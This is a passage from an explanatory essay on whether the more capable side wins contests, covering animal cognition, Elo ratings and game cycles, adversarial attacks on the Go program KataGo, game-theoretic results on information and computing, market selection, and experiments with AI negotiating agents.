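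Studies of wild animals can measure survival and breeding directly, but most use a single test, and the results that Matzel and colleagues review are mixed. Great tits that solved a problem had larger broods. Mountain chickadees with better spatial learning were more likely to survive their first winter, and male New Zealand robins with better spatial memory bred more successfully. But problem-solving did not predict mating success in spotted bowerbirds, and pheasants that learned a reversed rule faster were less likely to survive after release into the wild. A skill that helps a chickadee find its hidden seeds may not help a bird that lives differently.

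Comparisons between species provide a more direct test of success in new environments, because people have released animals in unfamiliar places around the world. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, Sol and colleagues (2005) examined more than 600 introductions of birds. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish a lasting population. These species also more often invented new ways of feeding, which suggests that flexible behaviour helped them. In 2008, Sol and colleagues reported a similar relationship for mammals.

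These introductions are a kind of natural experiment, but people did not choose the species or the places at random. They often released animals they expected to thrive, and released more of some species than of others. A population that starts with hundreds of animals is much less likely to die out than one that starts with five. Species that can live in many habitats also have an advantage, regardless of brain size. Closely related species tend to be similar in all these ways, so the successes of a dozen parrot species are not independent results. Sol and colleagues adjusted for several of these factors and the relationship remained, but brain size is still only a rough substitute for a test of ability.

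Establishing a population is also a modest success. Animals must find food and shelter and raise young in an unfamiliar place, but they don't have to outcompete the species already living there.

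## What it means to be the better player in a contest

Winning a contest, unlike settling in a new place, means beating a particular opponent. The usual measure of how good someone is at this is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It gives each player one number, R, and predicts results from the difference between two numbers:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

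A rating lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. If the winner can take at most 20 points, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a defeat.

The model assumes that one number per player is enough to determine the odds between any two players. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and odds multiply. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 100-to-1 favourite against C, even if A and C have never met.

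### When one number is not enough

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If they play each other equally often, each wins half their games, so all three get the same rating. The model then predicts 50% for every game, although anyone who knew about the cycle could pick the winner 70% of the time.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that similar players can distort the ratings further. If an exact copy of C joins these three, B has two opponents it usually beats, and A has two it usually loses to. The best-fitting ratings then put B about 70 points above A and predict that B will win 60% of their games, although B actually wins 30%. Nash averaging would give A, B and C the same ratings with or without the copy.

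*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) uses a family of three-player games to show that Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 is the favourite against both opponents, so player 1 should rank first. But player 2 wins 70% of their games overall and player 1 only 55%, and the best-fitting Elo ratings give player 2 a 61% chance of beating player 1.

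Their remedy is to give each player a second number, which they call consistency:

log odds that A beats B = consistency of A × consistency of B × (strength of A − strength of B)

A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player has close games with everyone. In the example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.08, 2.4 and 1.2 reproduce all three results almost exactly.

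Bertrand and colleagues also fitted their model to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a real-time war game. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, they found no cycles. StarCraft looked less orderly, even among pairs who had played more than 200 games.

In practice, a single rating often still predicts results well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that results from real games often violate Elo's assumptions, yet Elo ratings frequently predict new results better than more complex models do. This is because most players have played too few games for anyone to estimate those models' extra parameters accurately. The complex models do better when there are many games per player.

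### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any table of results between pairs of players is the sum of two parts, one that ranks the players and one made of cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calculates a player's rating as their average result against the whole population. The difference between two players' ratings is the ranking part of their result, and the rest is the cyclic part.

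In this example, a player's lead over an opponent is their win rate in percent minus 50, and their rating is their average lead. A leads B by 35 points, trails C by 5 and ties with itself, so A's rating is (35 − 5 + 0)/3, or 10. The same calculation gives B a rating of 0 and C a rating of −10.

| Game | First player's win rate | Lead | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 85% | +35 | +10 | +25 |
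| B against C | 85% | +35 | +10 | +25 |
| A against C | 45% | −5 | +20 | −25 |

The last column shows the cyclic part of each result, which works like rock-paper-scissors in that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin. Overall, A has the best average and C the worst, but C still beats A 55% of the time because the cyclic part of that result is larger than the ranking part.

Both parts depend on which players are in the table. If we had only ever seen rock and paper, we would think paper was the better choice. A missing match can also hide a cycle. Someone who had seen A play B and B play C, but never A play C, would see no sign of one. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems simply worse than another may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed yet.

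### Spinning tops

How much this matters for advanced AI depends on whether cycles persist among very strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that they mostly don't. Beginners lose in many different ways, and intermediate players have styles that work against some opponents and not others. The best players have fewer weaknesses that a particular style can exploit, so skill decides more of the results.

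They tested this on nine games. Eight were small board games: noughts and crosses, a version where making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each of these, they created about 1,000 programs that differed in how many moves ahead they searched and in their random choices, including some designed to lose. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program.

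To measure the cycles, the researchers first found a mixture of programs that no single program could beat on average. These programs formed the top cluster. The researchers then removed them, found another such mixture among the rest, and repeated this until no programs remained. A large cluster contains many programs that beat each other in cycles, and a cluster of one is a program with no rival at its level. The researchers also counted cycles of three programs directly.

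In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards either extreme, forming the shape of a spinning top. Studies of human players fit this pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) found that cycles in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, were strongest at middling Elo ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that chess players had more trouble raising their ratings at levels where cycles were common.

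Not all contests have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a field wins it. The clusters in this game kept growing with strength, because any fixed division loses to some other division, so the best players have to be unpredictable. The clusters also kept growing in a simplified form of poker. Wars and business rivalries also involve hidden choices about where to commit resources, so in this respect they may be more like Blotto than Go.

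The sample has weaknesses too. A 4×4 Go board has 16 points, compared with 361 on a full board. Czarnecki and colleagues also caution that AlphaStar's agents learned by trying to beat all the earlier ones, which could produce a narrow bottom whatever the shape of StarCraft. Most importantly, nobody had trained any of the board-game programs to beat one particular strong opponent.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

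KataGo is the strongest Go program anyone can download. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

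In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games without a handicap, but human amateurs could beat their program.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues' adversary program learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo, which it could also consult to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before the strongest one.

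The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead, and needed only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the corrected KataGo, found a deeper fault. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

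One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Elo ratings cannot describe these results. Based only on its games against KataGo, the adversary would be rated about 620 points above KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. The three form a cycle, and Czarnecki and colleagues' method, applied to just these three, would put them all in the top cluster. Wang and colleagues regard their result as evidence against the idea that cycles fade among very strong players. It is at least evidence that a cycle can include a very strong player, even if games between strong players rarely reveal it.

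### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set a small share of its practice games to start from positions like those in the attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after more training, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continued practice on such positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. New attackers beat all three. A further figure in the table, for the December 2023 network, comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research institute FAR.AI. KataGo looks further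 ahead when it makes more search visits per move, and 4,096 visits already make it much stronger than any human.

| Defender | Search visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
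| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different attackers with different amounts of training, so they don't show a steady trend. Defending against a known attack took little computing power, and the defences meant that new attacks needed more. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096. But the defences didn't generalise well. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to handle once they understand it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may develop weaknesses that it never learns to exploit. The May 2024 network is the latest they tested. They think a full solution will probably need a substantial change in design.

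### From high strength to victory over a given rival

KataGo's strength is still an excellent reason to expect it to beat a human who tries to play well. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either fault before they did. But its strength is not a good reason to expect it to beat a rival that has prepared specifically for it.

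To prepare, the attackers could play against a private copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Losing had no consequences for them, and the copy never learned from its defeats. Attacks were weaker without this access, but they still worked sometimes. The ring adversary won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never practised against. Human players who understood the trick have also beaten both programs. An AI system that a company distributes in identical copies gives its opponents much the same opportunity as KataGo did. Opponents have less opportunity if the system changes after each defeat or if nobody can test it in private.

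The adversary that beat KataGo was poor at Go, but skilled researchers had produced it with a great deal of computing. Someone who regards the researchers as the real opponent could say that KataGo lost to a more generally capable agent. This view is consistent with the idea that the more capable side wins, but it means we can no longer identify that side by its rating in the contest itself.

### Playing soundly and exploiting an opponent

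A player is sound if no opponent can beat them on average. Game theorists measure how far a player falls short of this standard by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against that player than against perfect play. Go is too large to calculate this exactly, but an attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability was high.

In rock-paper-scissors, the sound strategy is to choose at random, playing each move a third of the time. It breaks even on average against everyone, including people who play badly. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then wins half the games and loses a quarter of them. If a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0, always playing paper averages 0.25 points per game against this opponent, while the sound strategy averages 0.

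| Player | Against the rock-lover | Against the sound player | Against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | 0 | −1 |

In a rock-paper-scissors tournament against ten players who favor rock, the paper player finishes ahead of the sound player. If two of the ten always play scissors instead, the paper player and the sound player tie, and if three do, the sound player finishes ahead. The paper player and the sound player come out even when they play each other, so those games can't show which is better.

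The same can happen in chess. Suppose that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and that a flawless player chooses at random among the moves that keep the draw. It will never lose from the starting position, but it may give up small advantages and draw with masters whom a strong ordinary program would beat. If the flawless player scores 60% against a group of masters and the ordinary program scores 95%, the program will have a much higher rating, even though it can never beat the flawless player.

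Shin noticed a related weakness in KataGo, which he called "too perfect" because it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A trap that a perfect opponent would avoid is unsound, but it may be the best chance of catching up against a human. In handicap chess, a program trained to set such traps can beat people who would beat a stronger ordinary program with the same handicap.

An agent can try to combine the two approaches by playing soundly until it has learned an opponent's habits and then exploiting them. But each departure from sound play gives the opponent something to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who expects this can play rock too often for twenty games, then switch to scissors when the stakes rise to beat the agent's paper.

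## When theory says the more capable player wins

A rating summarises a player's past wins and losses. Game theorists can instead start from what a player is able to do and prove what follows from being able to do more. Their proofs require an exact definition of "more capable". It could mean having more strategies to choose from, better information, more computing power or more accurate beliefs, and the theorems about these depend on different assumptions.

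### Alone against nature

A farmer who can plant three crops is no worse off with seed for a fourth, because the farmer doesn't have to plant it. The best of four options is at least as good as the best of three. A weather forecast can't hurt either, since the farmer can ignore it.

It is harder to say when one forecaster is better than another. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and forecaster A is right on 90% of wet days and 90% of dry days. Forecaster B copies A's forecasts but reverses one in eight at random, and so is right 80% of the time. Nobody should prefer B for any decision, because anyone who hears A's forecasts could produce forecasts like B's by adding random errors. The mathematician David Blackwell proved the converse, that if every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with one source as with another, the second must be equivalent to a randomly scrambled version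 of the first. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended this result to sources with infinitely many possible reports.

Information therefore works much like extra options. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) shows that one source is better than another in Blackwell's sense exactly when it lets people match their actions to the state of the world in more ways.

Most pairs of sources can't be ranked like this. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One alarm sounds on every rainy day and half the dry ones, while another sounds on half the rainy days and never on a dry one. When the first alarm sounds, the chance of rain is 2/3, which doesn't help someone who would cancel a wedding only if the chance were above 80%. The second alarm does help, because it sounds only on rainy days. But when it is silent, the chance of rain is still 1/3, so it doesn't help someone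 who covers a woodpile whenever the chance is above 20%. That person is better off with the first alarm, because it is silent only on dry days. "Better informed" is often as ambiguous as "stronger" was for Tyson and Schwarzenegger.

Blackwell's result assumes a decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is and can weigh every option without spending time or effort. Real people and programs sometimes do worse with more information, for instance when they trust a bad forecast too much. The result also assumes that the environment doesn't react to what the decision-maker knows. That is true of the weather a farmer faces, but not of an opponent.

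### Contests where one side's gain is the other's loss

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Extra strategies are still safe here, in the sense that they cannot lower the average payoff that a player can guarantee:

guarantee = max over own strategies of (min over the opponent's strategies of the average payoff)

Strategies here include random mixtures of moves. Giving a player more strategies cannot lower the best worst-case result they can secure, because every old strategy is still available and has the same worst case as before.

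Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors may use only rock and paper. The best plan is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, and a good opponent will still win an average of 1/3 of a point per game. If the player may also use scissors, the average score they can guarantee rises from −1/3 to 0, whether or not the opponent knows about the new move. Better information can't lower this guarantee either, because it only adds plans of the form "if I see this, I'll do that", and the player can still use the old ones.

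This theorem compares a player with the same player before the change, not with the opponent, but it also has a consequence for contests. In a game with identical rules for both sides, two players with the same strategies can each guarantee an average of zero. If one of them gains more strategies, that player's guarantee cannot fall below zero. So a player who can do everything the opponent can do, and more, can at least break even on average. This is a very general version of the contest claim, but it does not guarantee a win, because the extra strategies may be useless.

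Real contests often don't meet its conditions. The two sides seldom start in equal positions, and one side can seldom do everything the other can. KataGo could legally make every move that its attacker could, but it could not find the moves that would have saved its ring of stones. Each program could find and carry out strategies that the other could not. A higher average score over many tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent can do everything its rival can.

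### When an extra move hurts

Wars, negotiations and business rivalries are rarely zero-sum, since both sides can lose. In such games, having an extra option can make a player worse off. Each cell in the following table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row plays B | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |

If Row can only play B, Column gets 2 from L and 1 from R, so Column plays L and Row gets 3. If Row can also play T, Column expects T, because Row gets 1 more from T than from B whatever Column does. Against T, Column gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so Column switches to R. Row's payoff falls from 3 to 1, and Column's from 2 to 1.

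We can read the game as a loan. Column decides whether to lend (L) or not (R), and Row either repays (B) or disappears with the money (T). Row is worse off for having T as an option because Column knows about it and Row can't make a binding promise not to use it. Row would get 4 if Column didn't know, and 3 again if a court could enforce the promise.

Information can hurt in the same way. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be good or worthless, and a good one is worth $800 to its owner and $1,000 to a buyer. If neither knows which it is, the car is worth $400 to the owner and $500 to the buyer, so both gain by trading at $450. If the owner learns which it is and the buyer knows this, they won't make that trade. At any price below $800, the owner would sell only a worthless car, and at $800 or more, the buyer would pay more than the $500 that an even chance of a good car is worth. Learning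 the car's quality therefore costs the owner $50 on average.

These examples support Patel's view that power in the real world depends heavily on trust. If everyone knows that an agent is a brilliant deceiver, they may all refuse to deal with it. But the ability to cheat can help an agent whose partners have no alternative. The loan example works only because Column can refuse and get 1. If refusing left Column with less than 0, Column would play L even against T, and Row would get 4.

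### How much extra computing it takes

Theorists have studied computing power using a simple kind of player, the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines the automaton's next move, and the opponent's reply determines which state comes next. In a game with two moves, an automaton that copies its opponent's last move needs two states, one for each move it might copy.

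In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player, the guesser, wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't. In a single round, neither player can do better than choosing at random, which gives an average score of zero. Over many rounds, a guesser with a large memory might work out the other player's pattern.

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that an automaton must be enormously larger than its opponent to benefit from its size in a repeated zero-sum game. As both automata grow, the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, even if one automaton's size is a polynomial in the other's. For large enough k, an automaton with k states would do almost as well against an opponent with k² or even k¹⁰ states as against one with k.

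An exponential advantage does matter. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) found how large an automaton must be to predict nearly every move of a smaller one with k states. In matching pennies, it needs about 2^k states. The larger automaton, as the guesser, averages close to a full point per round with 2.001^k states but falls just short of that with 1.999^k. In games with more moves, the base is the number of moves available to whichever player has fewer.

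Their proof builds an automaton that contains many random lists of guesses, each slightly longer than k, and tries them one after another. An opponent with k states must repeat a state within k + 1 rounds. If every guess in a list has been right up to then, the automaton can keep repeating the guesses it made between the two visits to that state and be right forever. A random list of k guesses is entirely right about once in 2^k attempts, so about 2^k lists are enough. The actual proof allows a few wrong guesses, so it needs slightly fewer lists.

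Counting states exaggerates the difficulty. For k = 100, 2^k is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but a memory of b bits can be in 2^b different states, so an automaton with 2¹⁰⁰ states needs only 100 bits of memory, about enough to store a 12-letter word. If the weaker automaton repeats a fixed list of 100 random moves, for example, any phone could record the list and predict the second pass. In practical terms, the stronger player needs enough working memory to hold the weaker player's list.

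The theorem assumes that players randomise only once, when they choose an automaton. A player who can randomise again every round, as a sound rock-paper-scissors player does, is safe from an opponent with any amount of computing power. The theorem also averages payoffs over endless play, so even a very long search doesn't lower the guesser's payoff. Neyman and Spencer leave open how long the smarter player needs. They report that a large enough automaton succeeds if the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds. They also report a conjecture that even an unlimited automaton gains nothing if the game is much shorter than that.

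Ben-Porath's theorem is less relevant to Go and chess than to contests of hiding and guessing, such as choosing where to patrol or when to inspect. Nobody can work out perfect play in Go or chess, even for a single game, so extra computing helps a player find good moves without predicting the opponent. In the simplest contests of hiding and guessing, everyone can work out good play, and a weaker side can easily protect itself by being unpredictable.

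### Lucky players and smart players

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991) uses a model to test whether evolution favours intelligence without limit, as we might expect if greater intelligence wins contests. Members of a large population meet at random to play the same game repeatedly. "Dumb" players always make the same move. Smart-1 players know how common each kind of dumb player is and respond sensibly. Smart-2 players also anticipate the smart-1 players, and each higher level anticipates the levels below it. Types that earn more leave more descendants.

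In some games this kind of reasoning leaves only one sensible move. Smart players all find it, and dumb players who make any other move die out. But dumb players who happen to make the right move earn as much as smart ones, so both survive. As Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart." Whenever the population's overall pattern of play settles down, no level of smartness drives out another. If there is a maximum level of smartness, dumb players never disappear for good. Evolution itself sets such a maximum if the resources needed to maintain smartness rise with each level, without limit.

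When a population always plays the same game, a player can easily be right by luck. Stahl argues that even in a population that plays many different games, dumb players could inherit a separate move for each one. With 3 moves per game and 10 games, there are 59,049 possible sets of instructions, and a large population might well include the best. With 100 games there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and no population could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Stahl replies that dumb players might get by with a few broad categories of game, which is possible but depends on the games.

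Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, reach the opposite conclusion by adding a steady supply of new situations. In a simple version of their model, one player chooses left or right and then a second player chooses between two outcomes, so the first needs to predict what the second will prefer. Naive players treat each unfamiliar game as completely new and consider only their own payoffs. Sophisticated players learn others' preferences by watching their choices, and apply this knowledge to unfamiliar games.

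Sophisticated players, who learn others' preferences, have far less to learn than naive players, who learn each game separately. With 100 possible outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs of outcomes to compare but 100 million ways to assign outcomes to the game's four endings. New outcomes also keep arriving. Robalino and Robson prove that players who learn others' preferences and choose the best response take over the population if the number of rounds between new outcomes grows faster than the number of outcomes but more slowly than its cube. If new outcomes arrive faster than this, neither kind of player can keep up. If they arrive more slowly, naive players eventually see almost every game and may do just as well. With three choices at each step instead of two, the upper limit rises from the cube to the eighth power, so sophisticated players take over across a much wider range of arrival rates.

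Within that range, sophisticated players win even if their way of thinking puts them at a small disadvantage in every game. It might not leave them worse off than naive players, who have to remember every game separately. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* similarly argues that one strategy suited to many kinds of interaction can be less burdensome overall than a collection of simple rules.

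In a familiar situation, it can be hard to tell a player that understands what it is doing from one that repeats what worked before. A vervet monkey on the losing side of a fight sometimes gives the leopard alarm call, and everyone scatters. It may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident and repeated it because it worked. Either monkey escapes this fight, but we would expect only the one that understands the others' fear to invent a different trick when the old one no longer applied.

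The result depends on a limited kind of novelty, in which new outcomes appear but the structure of the game and everyone's preferences stay the same, so old lessons still apply. Robalino and Robson accept that evolution could not cope with unrestricted novelty, which fits the no-free-lunch theorems. Many real environments probably mix the new and the familiar in this way.

The theory also assumes that each player belongs to a large population and meets opponents at random, so nobody gains by disguising their preferences. This assumption is less realistic for contests. Two rival states, or two companies that deal with each other for years, have good reason to disguise their preferences. A player who knows that an opponent is studying their choices can make a few misleading ones while little is at stake.

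### Who ends up with the money

Economists have often argued that markets reward accuracy. Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that firms which fail to maximise profits tend to lose resources, and Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better accumulate wealth and bring prices closer to the truth. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review attempts to check this reasoning with formal models.

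A betting game shows how the more capable player can win. A coin lands heads 60% of the time. One bettor knows this, while the other believes the coin is fair. Each starts with $100. In every round, both put all their money into a common pot, divided between heads and tails according to their beliefs. They then split the pot in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up. In the first round, the accurate bettor puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and the other puts $50 on each. If the coin lands heads, the accurate bettor ends the round with about $109 and the other with $91. If it lands tails, they end with about $89 and $111.

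Heads therefore multiplies the ratio of the accurate bettor's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. This stays true however rich either of them becomes. The typical growth per round is

1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02

After 100 rounds with 60 heads, growth of about 2% a round makes the accurate bettor about 7.5 times as rich as the other. The number of heads varies by luck, so the accurate bettor has an 18% chance of being behind after 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the chance is below 0.1%.

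QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, a set of lecture notes, explains that the growth rate depends on how far each trader's beliefs are from the truth. If every trader is wrong, the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth ends up with all the wealth, and prices come to reflect that trader's mistaken beliefs. If two traders are equally wrong, as when one thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other thinks 40%, wealth keeps shifting back and forth between them forever.

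Blume and Easley (2006) prove a much more general version in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. It requires complete markets, which means that people can trade on every possible event at every date, and it requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits. Who survives in the long run then depends only on people's beliefs and patience, not on their attitudes to risk.

The theorem also covers people who learn, and has an awkward implication for general ability. Among those who can eventually learn the truth, markets favour those who started with fewer possibilities in mind. Suppose a third bettor starts with the same wealth as the others, treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely and updates correctly after each toss. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, a bettor who knew the bias from the start would be about 8 times as rich as this learner. The learner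 would even be slightly behind the bettor who wrongly thinks the coin is fair. After 1,000 rounds with 600 heads, the learner would be far ahead of that bettor, but the one who always knew the bias would be about 26 times as rich as the learner. The learner would have done well with any coin, but wealth in this market depends only on results with this one. As in Stahl's model, someone who is right from the start does at least as well as someone who can learn the answer.

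### What stops accurate traders from winning

Saving can outweigh accuracy. Suppose the accurate bettor spends 5% of their wealth each round, while the bettor who thinks the coin is fair spends only 2%. The accurate bettor's relative wealth then shrinks by about 1% a round instead of growing by 2%. After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the accurate bettor has only a third as much as the other. Spending more is still reasonable if the accurate bettor prefers to enjoy the money sooner. The theorem is about who accumulates wealth, which is not necessarily what an intelligent agent wants.

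With incomplete markets, accurate traders can lose even if everyone is equally patient. Blume and Easley describe a case in which some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Accurate traders see that it is a poor investment, so they save less. The optimists keep saving, and eventually they own everything. In a complete market, the accurate traders could have bet directly against the events whose odds the optimists overestimated.

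Maximising expected profit can also be dangerous. Someone who bets everything on heads each round, at even odds with the same 60% coin, expects to gain 20% a round. After ten rounds the expected wealth is about six times the starting amount, but the chance of having nothing left is 99.4%. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe a similar result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A company that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses will almost surely bankrupt it eventually, whereas more cautious companies have a chance of surviving indefinitely. After a long time, nearly all the surviving companies may therefore be ones that did not maximise profits.

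Real markets are far from complete. Nobody can buy a contract on most events that affect a career or a company, and people generally can't pledge all their future earnings to back a bet. Growth of 2% a round takes many rounds to matter, and a person makes only a few decisions as large as buying a house. The theorem best describes active financial markets, where traders can act on small differences in accuracy thousands of times. Even there, it covers traders who disagree about the odds, not those with private information.

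Private information is harder to profit from because trading reveals it. If a well-informed trader buys heavily, the price rises and everyone else can infer that the news is good. In the extreme case where prices reveal all private information, better information brings no advantage. Blume and Easley report that George Mailath and Alvaro Sandroni built a model in which better-informed traders drive out others under some conditions, but that little more could be said about the question as of 2008. In a model by Emanuela Sciubba, traders have to pay for information, and the uninformed survive.

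Less accurate traders can also improve by copying the market. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that if traders learn from prices, even naively, prices can become more accurate than the most accurate trader. A very capable trader in such a market has to beat the combined knowledge of all the other traders, which is much harder than beating any one of them.

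## Contests between stronger and weaker AI systems

In the coin game, the accurate bettor and the mistaken one started with equal money and differed only in their beliefs. Real contests are rarely such clean comparisons, because the more capable side usually has other advantages too. An experiment can approximate this comparison by randomly assigning people stronger or weaker AI agents and comparing the results.

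### A market with two kinds of negotiator

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, which the company ran on its own staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene once trading started.

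The market ran four times in parallel with the same employees. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

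People did better with Opus. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, worked out from the p-values that Anthropic reported.

| Outcome | Advantage of Opus over Haiku | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.1 more | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 more | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 less | $0.50 to $4.40 |
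| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | −0.2 to 13.5 |

The average price was about $20, so having Opus was worth roughly an eighth of the price to either a buyer or a seller. The average person took part in 5.4 deals in the real run, so two extra deals is a large difference. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The experiment randomly assigned models to people, but it didn't randomize which deals took place. If Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades, the price figures overstate their skill at haggling. The sums were small and the traders were colleagues. Both models came from one company, so the experiment can't show how models from different developers would fare against each other. The price advantage would disappear if everyone had Opus, because the buyer loses whatever the seller gains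 on the price.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic worries that people with worse agents might lose out in real markets without realising it. The survey is weak evidence for this, however. Only a split of 20 to 8 or wider would have been statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

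### Model strength and bargaining style

Some employees told their agents to be nice, and others told them to bargain hard. Hard bargaining had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and adjusting for that nearly eliminated the difference. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger competition in which style mattered more. The researchers invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in three situations, which were buying a chair, agreeing a tenancy and settling a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so model strength could not explain the differences between them.

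Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents closed more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, they also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Both results can be true because a failed negotiation earns little. For example, if failed negotiations earn zero points, a warm agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations at 50 points each averages 45 points, while a dominant agent that reaches a deal in 70% at 60 points each averages 42.

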